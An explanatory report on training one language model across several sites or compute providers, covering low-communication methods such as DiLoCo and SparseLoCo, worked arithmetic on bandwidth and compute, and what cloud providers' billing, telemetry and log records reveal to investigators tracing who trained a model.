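# Training one AI model across many compute providers, and the effect on tracing who trained it

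## What records does a training run leave, and who holds them?

A training run is the whole computation that turns data into one trained AI model. For a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, the data is mostly text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a long list of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. At each step, the chips pass some text through the model, measure how badly it predicted the next token, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. After many steps, the developer has a file of weights, and anyone who holds that file can copy, sell or publish it.

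Tracing a run means establishing afterwards who trained a model, on which hardware, where and when. A regulator may want this information, as may a court assigning liability for harm caused by an AI system. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) compares the problem with finance and telecommunications, where the law requires companies to keep records that investigators may need later. In AI, the natural record-keepers are the compute providers, which supply the chips for a run.

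### Size, and why it took one building

Engineers count the size of a run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. For the transformer, the design behind most language models, Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, use the standard estimate of six operations per parameter for each token. Two of the six go into the prediction and four into working out the corrections. So:

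total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 70 billion, or 4.2 × 10¹¹, FLOP per token and 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. That is somewhat below 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute threshold (an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies) in the European Union's AI Act.

Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. The example run is roughly a sixteenth of that size, so at the same rate it would take about 3,800 H100s for 90 days, or a single H100 for more than 900 years.

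Those thousands of chips have to work as one machine, so they have usually been in one building. In data parallelism, the most common arrangement, many copies of the model train side by side on different portions of the text. After every step they pool their corrections, called gradients, so that all the copies stay identical. With one two-byte gradient for each parameter, the example model's gradients total 140 gigabytes per copy per step, and a step typically lasts seconds. The weights alone also exceed the 80 gigabytes of memory on an H100, so each copy must be split across several chips, which also exchange intermediate results during each step. Data centres carry this traffic over specialised links between chips and between servers, which are far faster than an ordinary internet connection.

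### What one cloud company keeps

Suppose the developer of the example model rents all 3,800 chips from one cloud company. The first record is a contract. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has published a customer contract of CoreWeave, an American cloud company that specialises in AI. The contract refers to an order form, a use policy and a data processing agreement, and it lets the customer use the machines to serve its own customers. The name on a contract can therefore be a middleman's rather than the developer's.

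Providers also hold records of the customer's identity. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of large and small ones. The identity records they list are names, e-mail addresses, phone numbers, identity documents, bank and card details, tax identifiers, and the IP address and device behind each login. These are the least reliable of the records, because a customer can give false details. A know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which the provider verifies who is renting its hardware, makes them more reliable, though laws on such checks differ from country to country. Other firms may also hold some of the payment records. Under CoreWeave's *Terms of Service*, for example, outside payment processors handle the billing for batch computing.

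The record of hardware and hours is much harder for a customer to alter. A provider has to know which machines it assigned to whom, and for how long, to bill its customers, and Heim and colleagues judge altering this record highly difficult or impossible. The record is also enough to estimate the total computation, a method they call compute accounting, by multiplying the number of chips by the hours, the speed of each chip, and the share of that speed that real work achieves. For 3,800 H100s over 90 days, or about 8.2 million chip-hours, this gives roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is the most any single run could have used, because the same chips could have trained one large model, trained several small ones, or run an existing model for its users.

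Telemetry, the technical measurements a provider collects about a workload, narrows down what that workload could be. Providers already monitor power use and the traffic between machines to keep their clusters healthy. In 2024 only some of them also collected chip-level figures, such as how busy each processor and its memory were. CoreWeave now does this as standard. According to its *Hardware observability*, Nvidia's monitoring tool comes pre-installed on every server, and CoreWeave collects more than 200 million measurements a second across all its customers. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine ordinary chip readings, taken once a second, to tell training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, without seeing the code or the data.

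Providers also measure how much data enters and leaves a cluster, and some charge for it. A run inside one building exchanges little data with the outside during training, so sustained traffic with another site can be a sign that machines there took part.

Administrative logs tie the machines to particular people. Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview* describes entries that show who created a virtual machine, usually with the account's e-mail address and the IP address the request came from. Customers cannot turn that log off, but most logs of who read or changed the stored data are off unless the customer turns them on.

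The last kind of record is support correspondence. When chips fail during a three-month run, engineers write to the provider's help desk. Google Cloud keeps these exchanges, according to its *Cloud Privacy Notice*. They may be the only part of the provider's records where the customer describes the work in its own words.

Otherwise, the purpose of the work largely has to be inferred. Heim and colleagues found that providers do not normally collect a customer's code, training data or training settings. Providers access this material only with permission, when cluster maintenance requires it, or when the law compels them. CoreWeave's *Privacy Policy* does not cover data the company processes on a customer's behalf, and Google Cloud also handles customers' content under separate terms. *Compute Monitoring* (2025), an article in a Harvard law journal, discusses laws that would require providers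 to access and disclose more than usage and transaction data. A less intrusive option is confidential computing, which could use hardware to verify chosen facts about a computation while keeping the rest secret. In 2024, Heim and colleagues still considered its use for checking training runs a research problem.

### How long the records last

Much depends on when the investigator arrives. The table sets out some current periods. The figures for logs and measurements come from Google Cloud's *Logging quotas and usage limits*, from two pages by Amazon's cloud arm, AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* and AWS's *GetMetricStatistics*, and, for Microsoft's Azure, from the University of Illinois' *What is logged in Azure and how long are the logs retained?*

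| Provider | Record | Retention period |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Payments and billing | Typically at least 5 years |
| Google Cloud | Most personal data about accounts and usage | Up to 180 days |
| Google Cloud | Administrative actions, such as creating a machine | 400 days |
| Google Cloud | Other logs | 30 days by default |
| AWS | Administrative actions | 90 days |
| AWS | Measurements at one-minute detail | 15 days |
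| AWS | Measurements at five-minute detail | 63 days |
| AWS | Measurements at one-hour detail | 455 days |
| Azure | Administrative actions | 90 days |

Payment records outlast more detailed records of a training run. Two years after a run on Google Cloud, an investigator can count on the payment records and perhaps little else. On AWS, the one-minute measurements from the start of a 90-day run disappear long before the run ends. Detailed records are kept longer only if the customer chooses to archive them. AWS's *How CloudTrail works* explains how to keep administrative events for more than 90 days.

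However, Google Cloud keeps data beyond its published retention periods when an enforceable legal demand requires it, or when it needs the data to investigate fraud or abuse, so an early demand can preserve records that would otherwise be deleted. The published periods mostly cover logs that the customer can open. Heim and colleagues point out that no major provider publishes exactly how it allocates, measures and invoices usage, and the companies may well hold more records than their manuals describe.

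### How close one file comes to a name

If the investigator is in time, one provider's records can nearly identify the developer. Few customers of any cloud rent enough chips for a very large run, so the list of candidates is short from the start. For each one, the provider can supply the contracting company, the payer, a location, dates and an upper limit on the FLOP, and telemetry can show whether the chips were probably used for training. These records may narrow the list to one candidate.

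The provider's file cannot show which released model came out of the run. The finished weights leave the cluster as one more large transfer, and the provider records only the volume of data. Suppose an anonymous model with 70 billion parameters appears online in the summer, and one customer used about the right number of chip-hours in the spring. That is a good lead, but the customer may have trained a different model of similar size or abandoned the run halfway. To settle the matter from the provider's side, an investigator would need the customer's code, data or saved weights, which providers do not normally open.

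Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 technical means of overseeing AI computation and rated providers' usage and billing records as ready for use today. But each provider's records cover only the use of its own computers, and nobody combines them across companies. The records also leave out developers that own their data centres.

### When the run is in more than one place

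That edge matters more as runs spread across sites. One reason they spread is that it is hard to find enough electricity for the largest runs at one site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts their demand at well above 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use, and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Another reason is that some training methods let distant clusters combine their progress only occasionally, over ordinary internet links.

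Kryś and colleagues object that policy debates run two different things together. By distributed training they mean training at several distant sites under one central organiser. By decentralised training they mean training on hardware that a community contributes, without such an organiser. They chart the possibilities by the number of parties that contribute and the number of places where the chips stand:

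| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| One party | Centralised: Grok 3, from xAI | Distributed: GPT-4.5, from OpenAI |
| Many parties | A question mark: no known example | Decentralised: INTELLECT-1, from the startup Prime Intellect and outside contributors |

In July 2025 no training system was fully decentralised, and conference slides by Kryś and colleagues mark the absence of a central organiser as still "to be achieved". This could help an investigator, because a coordinator can keep its own records. The coordinator is the organisation or software that admits participants, assigns data and combines their updates.

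But the chart omits who owns the hardware, and therefore who holds the files, which is important for tracing a run. When ownership is included, there are three kinds of split.

One company may spread a training run over many of its own sites. The records are then stored in several places, but the company holds all of them and can combine them if it chooses to or if a court orders it to.

One developer may rent chips from many clouds. On the chart, this counts as distributed training, in the same box as GPT-4.5, because a single organisation still directs the work, but the records are quite different. If the example run were split evenly across four clouds, each provider would have records of a customer using about 950 chips and 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Those records would look complete but would leave out the work done on the other three clouds.

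Many contributors may also lend hardware to a common run. Some own their machines, while others rent them from a cloud provider for the run. The provider's records identify the contributor who rented the machines, but not necessarily whoever organised the run. If there is a coordinator and it kept a list of participants, that list is the closest thing to a full one.

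## How can clusters that rarely communicate train one model?

A training run can be split across sites only if it can work over the links between them. Inside a data centre, the network between servers can carry 3,200 gigabits a second (Gb/s). The sites that trained INTELLECT-1 had connections of 0.5 to 4 Gb/s, according to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024). To train over such links, sites must exchange far less data without harming the model's quality.

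### Why ordinary training overwhelms an internet link

In ordinary data-parallel training, no copy of the model can begin its next step until it has the average of every copy's gradients. A common way to compute that average is a ring all-reduce. The machines form a ring, and each one cuts its gradients into as many pieces as there are machines. Each machine passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on, until every machine holds the finished total for one piece. The finished pieces then travel around the ring again so that every machine ends up with all of them. With n machines, each one sends:

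2 × (n − 1) / n × the size of the gradients

For large n this is close to twice the size of the gradients, however many machines take part.

The 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section has 140 gigabytes (GB) of gradients. If four clouds trained it this way, each would have to send 210 GB at every step. That would take 28 minutes over a 1 Gb/s link, while the computation in a step takes only seconds.

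Home connections are far slower, with typical upload speeds of about 60 megabits a second (Mb/s). *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that exchanging the gradients of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, once at that speed would take about eight days, using 32 bits for each gradient. The model's training needed some 235,000 such exchanges, which would take about 5,000 years. The largest model that could complete an exchange in ten minutes would have only about 600 million parameters.

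### DiLoCo, step by step

The method behind most of the recent work is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, from Google DeepMind. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each site train alone for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their progress. Each site is a node, meaning one self-contained group of chips that takes part in the run from a single place. The chips inside a node still exchange data at every step, over their fast local links. Between the nodes, one round goes like this:

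1. Every node copies the current shared weights, θ.
2. Each node takes H training steps alone, on its own share of the data. These are the inner steps. They use AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, which keeps running averages of each parameter's recent gradients and uses them to decide how far to move it. Node i finishes with its own weights, θᵢ.
3. Each node subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with. The result is its pseudo-gradient: Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
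4. The k nodes average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / k.
5. The outer step uses that average to update the shared weights, and the next round begins.

The pseudo-gradient is not really a gradient. It is the net effect of hundreds of small changes, but the outer step treats it as if it were one gradient. The simplest outer step would subtract Δ from θ, which gives the plain average of the nodes' weights. DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum instead, which also takes account of earlier rounds:

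m ← βm + Δ

θ ← θ − α(Δ + βm)

Here m is a weighted sum of past pseudo-gradients, β sets how slowly their weights shrink with age, and α sets the step size. Douillard and colleagues used α = 0.7 and β = 0.9.

For example, suppose a single weight starts at 1.00, with two nodes and an empty memory. One node moves the weight to 0.90 and the other to 0.94, so their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.06, and the average is 0.08. The memory m becomes 0.08, and the outer step subtracts 0.7 × (0.08 + 0.9 × 0.08), or about 0.106. The new shared weight is 0.894, slightly past either node's value. If the average pseudo-gradient in the next round is 0.05, the memory rises to 0.122 and the weight moves by 0.112. That is more than twice as far as the nodes moved it on average, because two rounds in a row have pushed it the same way. In the 2023 experiments, this outer step worked better than plain averaging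 or Adam, a close relative of AdamW.

Much of the method is older than large language models. Douillard and colleagues trace it to 2017 work by McMahan and colleagues on federated learning, in which phones train a shared model on data that stays on the phone and a server averages the results. The underlying technique is local SGD, named after stochastic gradient descent, the basic method of adjusting weights using small random samples of data. Stich studied it in 2019 as a way to reduce communication. In 2021, Reddi and colleagues replaced the averaging with a second, outer optimiser. An earlier system had used Nesterov momentum in the outer step, but with only two copies of a small model that synchronised every 20 steps. DiLoCo used AdamW as the inner optimiser and Nesterov momentum as the outer one, and increased the interval to 500 steps, with up to 64 nodes.

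A larger H reduces traffic but lets the nodes' weights drift further apart before averaging. In a model with 150 million parameters, raising H from 50 inner steps to 1,000 cut communication by a factor of 20 and increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 2.9%.

### The arithmetic of INTELLECT-1

INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters. With ordinary data parallelism and 32-bit gradients, each copy of the model would have to combine 40 GB with the others at every step. Jaghouar and colleagues used DiLoCo with H = 100 and rounded each number in the pseudo-gradient to 8 bits, so each copy had to combine 10 GB every 100 steps. Combining less often reduced the data by a factor of 100, and using 8 bits instead of 32 reduced it by another factor of 4, for a total of 400.

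The software rounds the numbers by dividing the range within six standard deviations of their mean into 256 buckets. It sends each number's bucket number instead of its full value, and the receiver looks up the average value in that bucket. The nodes still add the numbers in 32-bit precision, so the rounding affects only the data sent between them.

The run had up to 14 nodes. With 14, each node would send 2 × 13/14 × 10 GB per exchange under the ring formula, or a little under 20 GB. Sending 20 GB (160 gigabits) takes 40 seconds at 4 Gb/s and a little over five minutes at 0.5 Gb/s, which fits reasonably well with the 1 to 7 minutes that Jaghouar and colleagues give in their introduction.

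In the detailed measurements, the median exchange took 103 seconds when all the nodes were in the United States, 382 seconds when some were in Europe, and 469 seconds when some were also in Asia. The last figure implies an effective speed of about a third of a gigabit per second. A ring is only as fast as its slowest link, and some links slowed down for no apparent reason. The private network connecting the nodes also became a bottleneck between continents. To limit the delays, a background program kept measuring the links and looked for the order of nodes that made the slowest link in the ring as fast as possible.

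A hundred inner steps took about 38 minutes, so even the global arrangement spent 83% of its time computing. Without DiLoCo, each node would have had to send close to 80 GB after every 23 seconds of computation. That transfer would have taken 160 seconds on the fastest link, leaving the chips idle about seven-eighths of the time.

### Spreading the exchange out

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic, but everything still crosses the link at once, and the chips sit idle while it does. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) divides the model, which is a stack of processing stages called layers, into fragments of a few layers each. The fragments synchronise on separate schedules. With two fragments and H = 100, the first synchronises at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the second at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between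 exchanges, so the total volume stays the same, but the largest single transfer shrinks. In a 24-layer model with three layers per fragment, it is an eighth of the original size.

The nodes also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the average arrives a few steps later, each node applies the outer step to that fragment and can blend the result with its own newer version, for instance in equal parts. A delay of up to ten inner steps barely affected the model, but Douillard and colleagues recommend at most five because longer delays save little extra time.

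The remaining change was to send only four bits for each number, one for its sign and three for its rough size. In a test that trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens across two nodes, ordinary data parallelism exchanged 441 terabytes and would have taken 109 hours over a 1 Gb/s link. With all the changes, Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 1.1 terabytes and would have taken 53 minutes over the same link. Either method would have taken 40 minutes on an infinitely fast link.

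In simulations, ordinary data parallelism needed 100, 200 and 300 Gb/s to keep the chips busy 95% of the time for models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, respectively. The streaming version needed 1 to 5 Gb/s at all three sizes. It benefits because a bigger model takes longer to compute each step, which leaves more time for the transfer. The simulations ignore delays inside the data centres, so they show what the long-distance links require but not how a complete system would perform.

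### Sending only the largest changes

At four bits per parameter, the pseudo-gradient of a 72-billion-parameter model is still 36 GB. A more drastic option is top-k selection, which sends only the k largest entries and treats the rest as zero. Douillard and colleagues tried this in 2025 and found that it hurt the model much more than rounding did.

Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, suggest that the outer momentum is to blame. It remembers the few large entries that got through and keeps pushing in those directions, so they dominate later rounds. Their method, SparseLoCo, drops the outer momentum. Each node instead keeps a buffer, e, of everything it has not yet sent:

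e ← βe + Δᵢ

s = the k largest entries of e, each rounded to 2 bits

e ← e − s

The nodes average what they receive from one another and subtract a multiple of that average from the shared weights. Keeping the unsent remainder for later is called error feedback. Suppose a parameter's pseudo-gradient is 0.01 in every round, and an entry must reach 0.025 to be among the largest. With β = 0.95, the buffer holds 0.010 after one round, 0.0195 after two and 0.0285 after three, when the node sends it. Nodes therefore eventually send small but persistent changes, while changes that keep reversing direction mostly cancel out.

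The buffer accumulates past pseudo-gradients much as momentum does, which may be why SparseLoCo works without the outer momentum. To test this, Sarfi and colleagues gave each DiLoCo node its own momentum and removed its largest entries after every exchange. The model was almost as good as with ordinary DiLoCo, but clearly worse when they removed the momentum altogether. SparseLoCo slightly outperformed DiLoCo at the best settings. Sending random entries worked much worse than sending the largest ones. Rounding the entries to two bits worked as well as using 32, but rounding them to one bit ruined the model.

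Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used SparseLoCo to train a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet. Outsiders could join the run without prior approval. A node in such a run, together with whoever operates it, is called a peer. The compression figure they report, more than 146-fold, follows from the settings:

- The software divides the parameters into chunks of 4,096 and selects 64 entries from each.
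- Since 4,096 is 2¹², it takes 12 bits to say where in the chunk an entry belongs. The value takes another 2 bits, which makes 14 bits per entry.
- The peer therefore sends 64 × 14 = 896 bits per chunk. Sending all 4,096 values at 32 bits each would take 131,072 bits.
- 131,072 / 896 ≈ 146.

So most of the data a peer sends encodes positions rather than values. A more efficient encoding could in theory cut each position to about 7.4 bits, but Lidin and colleagues found that it slowed the process too much. The compression figure is also relative to 32-bit numbers, and falls to about 37-fold when the comparison is with 8-bit pseudo-gradients like those of INTELLECT-1. The peers also exchanged updates more often, every 30 inner steps.

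With these settings, each peer uploads about 2 GB per round. Downloads are larger, because different peers select different entries and each peer fetches everyone else's files separately. With 20 contributing peers, each downloads about 37 GB per round. Each peer uploaded its file to online storage at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and the others downloaded it from there, so the peers did not connect to each other directly.

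Lidin and colleagues report that communication took 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of computation, with each node limited to 500 Mb/s down and 110 Mb/s up. This is hard to reconcile with the data volumes, since downloading 37 GB at 500 Mb/s would take ten minutes. If the limit applied to each of the eight chips in a peer, the download would take about 75 seconds, close to the reported time. The volumes are more reliable for estimating traffic because they follow directly from the settings.

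### Training without waiting for every site

In the original DiLoCo, a round ends only when the last node has finished, so one slow site delays all the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that removes this dependence. Its nodes, called learners, train continuously and never wait for each other. A central synchroniser, which runs on ordinary processors rather than AI chips, holds the shared weights and takes the outer steps.

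At every step, each learner reports how many steps it has taken and how many tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment. When a fragment is due, the synchroniser waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum, have reported. It then collects the fragment from them, combines the versions, takes the outer step and sends the result back to all the learners. The synchroniser leaves out any learner that is offline. That learner can catch up later from the updates it missed or, after a long absence, by copying the weights and optimiser state of a healthy learner.

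The Decoupled DiLoCo team usually set the quorum to one, so a single working learner was enough to keep the run going. On its own, however, that setting often left the synchroniser with only one learner's work to use. They therefore added a grace window, a short extra wait that gives slower learners time to report. The wait has to fit into the spare time before the result is due:

spare time = steps allowed for the exchange × time per step − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronise)

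The synchroniser also has to decide how much each learner's work should count. It uses this formula:

weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed / steps taken)

A learner that has processed 24 million tokens in 24 steps gets twice the weight of one that has completed only 12 steps of the same size, and four times the weight of one that has taken 24 steps with half as many tokens in each. The formula gives more weight to learners that have processed more data and to those that use more tokens per step, since a step based on more tokens gives a more reliable direction.

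Taking a plain average also shrinks the update, because pseudo-gradients from different learners point in almost unrelated directions and partly cancel. With 16 learners, the average is about a quarter as long as each pseudo-gradient. For most of the model, the team therefore averaged the lengths and directions separately, then combined the two.

Simulations for a model with 5 billion parameters show how fast the links must be for the chips to spend 95% of their time computing. Speeds in the table are in Gb/s.

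| Computing time per step | Data centres | Ordinary data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo, 16-bit | Decoupled DiLoCo, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 | 113 | 1.9 | 0.49 |
| 1 second | 8 | 198 | 3.3 | 0.84 |
| 5 seconds | 2 | 23 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 5 seconds | 8 | 40 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Going from two data centres to eight raises the required bandwidth by a factor of 1.75, which matches the ring formula. Longer steps lower the required bandwidth because they leave more time to send the same data.

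The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight learners spread across the United States. Training ran about as fast as with all eight in one data centre. Ordinary data parallelism over the same distances was more than ten times slower, but the team calls this comparison somewhat contrived because anyone planning a large run with that method would have reserved faster links.

### Splitting the model or the task instead

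All the DiLoCo methods give every node a complete copy of the model, which rules out machines with too little memory to hold one. Pipeline splitting avoids this limit by assigning each node only some of the layers. The first node runs the text through its layers and passes the intermediate results, called activations, to the next. Gradients travel back along the same route. Epoch AI describes two examples, a method called SWARM and the work of Pluralis Research, a company that builds models on volunteers' hardware.

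The activations have to cross the link at every step, so the volume can be large. In a model the width of Covenant-72B, each token has 8,192 activations at the boundary between two nodes. At two bytes per activation, a million tokens produce about 16 GB of traffic in each direction. Pluralis found a way to restrict the activations to a much smaller set of possible values, which cuts the traffic by up to a factor of 100. Chips also spend a smaller share of their time waiting when the model is larger, because doubling the width doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation. Pluralis has used pipeline splitting to train models with about 8 billion parameters, one of them through a volunteer network.

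Reinforcement learning, which developers use after the main training to improve a model's reasoning, allows a different division of labour. The model makes many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. In the asynchronous version, the nodes that generate the attempts can use weights that are a few steps out of date, often two to five, so they can keep working while new weights are on the way. These nodes receive weights and send back text, and do not have to compute or exchange gradients.

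Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 in this way, starting from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 nodes took part, and those that generated the attempts used about four times as much computation as those that updated the weights. The full weights of such a model take up 64 GB at two bytes per parameter, so most of the traffic consists of weights sent out to the nodes that generate attempts. Most of the nodes in such a run are only running the model, as they would for a chatbot's users, so a record that classifies work by how the chips behave could miss that they are part of a training run.

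### What the methods change for an investigator

The traffic in a DiLoCo run depends mainly on the number of parameters and the length of the rounds. At each exchange, a node with a thousand chips sends as much as a node with eight. Suppose the four clouds trained the 70-billion-parameter example in rounds of 100 inner steps, with 8-bit pseudo-gradients and 4 million tokens per step in each cloud. Each cloud would complete a step about every eight seconds and send 105 GB about every 14 minutes. That averages 1 Gb/s, compared with about 200 Gb/s if the clouds exchanged two-byte gradients at every step.

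One gigabit a second is a low rate for a cluster of 950 chips, but over 90 days it adds up to nearly 1,000 terabytes from each cloud. A provider that meters outgoing data would therefore have a record of a large transfer. Training smaller models requires sending much less data. An INTELLECT-1 node sent about 60 Mb/s on average, roughly what a home connection can upload.

How the nodes are connected determines where the data goes. In a ring, each node sends its updates to one neighbour and receives them from another, and these neighbours can change when the software reorders the ring. One node's traffic records may therefore reveal only a few of the others. With a central synchroniser or shared storage, every node communicates with the same system, so whoever runs that system could know about all of them.

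Nodes can also join or leave during training. When Douillard and colleagues discarded half of all pseudo-gradients at random, perplexity rose by only 2.1%. They also found that doubling the number of nodes halfway through a run produced about as good a model as halving it, provided the total computation was the same. INTELLECT-1 started with four nodes and grew to 14. Each new node copied the current weights from an active node, which took 30 to 60 minutes, while the others paused. The software removed any node that had sent no signal for six seconds. But when four of 12 nodes dropped out at once, the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy of the model.

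One provider's records may cover only a few days of a run that lasted for weeks. An investigator would overestimate the computation by multiplying the largest number of chips in use at once by the length of the whole run, and would miss some participants by looking only at providers active from start to finish.

The sites also don't need the same hardware. The chips within a node generally have to match, but different nodes can use different kinds. Decoupled DiLoCo combined two types of Google's AI chips in one run, where the slowest learners were 18% slower than the fastest, and then added random differences in speed. When the system waited for all eight learners, it did useful work only 84% of the time. A quorum of one with the grace window raised that to 100% and produced a model of about the same quality. To estimate the size of a mixed run, an investigator has to count the hours for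 each type of chip separately, multiply them by that chip's speed, and add the results.

Nodes in these training runs hold model weights, which could make tracing easier. A node in a DiLoCo run regularly receives the complete shared weights, so any participant may have saved a copy that an investigator could compare with a released model. In pipeline splitting, a node has only its own layers, so an investigator could compare them with only part of the model.

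Decoupled DiLoCo can also produce an unusually detailed log. The result of a run depends on which learners report in time, so engineers need a record to repeat it exactly. The system can log which learners contributed to each outer step, how many tokens each had processed, and when each one failed or returned. Replaying the log reproduces the run bit for bit. If the coordinator kept the log, an investigator could work out how much each learner contributed and when, but would need a separate list of who operated each one.

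## How large can a split run be, and what does splitting cost?

By March 2026, the largest model that many parties had trained together over the internet was Covenant-72B, which took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The table compares it with other split runs and with two models of similar size, each trained in a single cluster. For all but Google's run, the parameter counts, token counts and scores come from Lidin and colleagues, and the compute totals are calculated with the usual formula, 6 × parameters × training tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects, and random guessing scores 25%.

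| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Internet, approved contributors | MMLU 32.7% |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Internet, approved contributors | MMLU 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Internet, open to anyone | MMLU 67.1% |
| Google's Decoupled DiLoCo test | 12 billion | Not published | Unknown | Google's own sites in four US regions | Over 20 times faster than conventional methods |
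| K2, from the LLM360 project | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | One cluster | MMLU 65.5% |
| LLaMA-2-70B, from Meta | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10²³ | One cluster | MMLU 65.6% |

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports links of 2 to 5 Gb/s between Google's four regions, a speed that existing connections between data centres can provide. More recently, in November 2026, the company Core Automation trained a model with roughly 32 billion parameters across sites about 9,000 miles apart. By the same formula, a model of that size would need about 52 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 12-billion-parameter model would need about 139 trillion. No run in the table with a published token count used more than 2 trillion.

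Covenant-72B's training compute is also about 210 times smaller than the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, and it is further still below that of the largest commercial models. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the biggest training runs over the internet had used 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. This was about a thousandth of its estimate for models such as xAI's Grok 4, which suggests roughly 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4. If the largest commercial runs kept growing fivefold a year, as Epoch AI says they recently had, they would now use about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do all of Covenant-72B's training computation in under half an hour at the speed Epoch AI estimates for the site.

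Even a small organisation can use far more training compute than Covenant-72B did if it has enough hardware. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes a run that Marin, an open research project with ten full-time staff, began in August 2026. The model has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion of them for any one token, and Marin planned to train it on 18 trillion tokens. Counting only the parameters in use, that is about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or five times the compute used for Covenant-72B.

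### What splitting costs when everything else is equal

To measure the effect of splitting, researchers have to train the same model on the same data with and without it. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) did this in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* for models from 35 million to 10 billion parameters. They trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter and had the DiLoCo nodes synchronise every 30 steps. For models of up to 2.4 billion parameters, they also searched for the best settings for each method separately, so that neither had the advantage of better tuning.

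They compared the models by their loss, or prediction error, on unseen text. The table shows how far DiLoCo's loss was above (+) or below (−) that of ordinary data-parallel training.

| Parameters | 1 node | 2 nodes | 4 nodes | 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
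| 4 billion | −0.22% | −0.18% | +0.18% | Not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.19% | −0.19% | +0.29% | Not tested |

More nodes generally made the model worse, but less so for larger models. The column for one node shows DiLoCo without any splitting. A single node still takes the outer steps, which seem to help by themselves. Where DiLoCo with two nodes beats ordinary training, the outer steps are probably the reason.

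The last two rows are less certain than the others because Charles and colleagues predicted the best settings at those sizes from the smaller models instead of searching for them. When they predicted the settings differently, the 10-billion-parameter model with one node came out 0.6% worse than ordinary training instead of 0.19% better. Differences of a few tenths of a percent can therefore come from tuning alone.

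A percentage of loss means little to anyone who has to pay for chips, but the same experiments allow a conversion into computation. For DiLoCo with one node, Charles and colleagues found that loss falls with the number of parameters, N, roughly as N^−0.096. With 20 tokens per parameter, a run takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP, so loss falls with total computation, C, as C^−0.048. To make up for a higher loss, a developer has to increase the computation by:

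extra computation = (loss with many nodes / loss with one node)^(1 / 0.048)

At 2.4 billion parameters, training on eight nodes takes about 35% more computation than training on one to produce an equally good model. The loss was 2.351 with eight nodes and 2.317 with one, a ratio of 1.0147. Raising that ratio to the power of 20.8 gives 1.35.

Epoch AI estimates from the same experiments that splitting multiplies the computation needed by about 1.5, which matches the formula's result for the model with 550 million parameters. It extends the pattern to 10,000 nodes and gets a factor of six, or about 14% more computation each time the number of nodes doubles. Charles and colleagues tested no more than eight nodes, so the figure for 10,000 is a guess. It may be too high for large models, because the penalty shrank as the models grew.

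Developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so Charles and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 16 times as many, using one, two and four nodes. The gaps between the methods stayed much the same. They also varied the number of steps between exchanges from 1 to 300. Synchronising at every step worked worst. Beyond that, longer intervals raised the loss, but less so in larger models.

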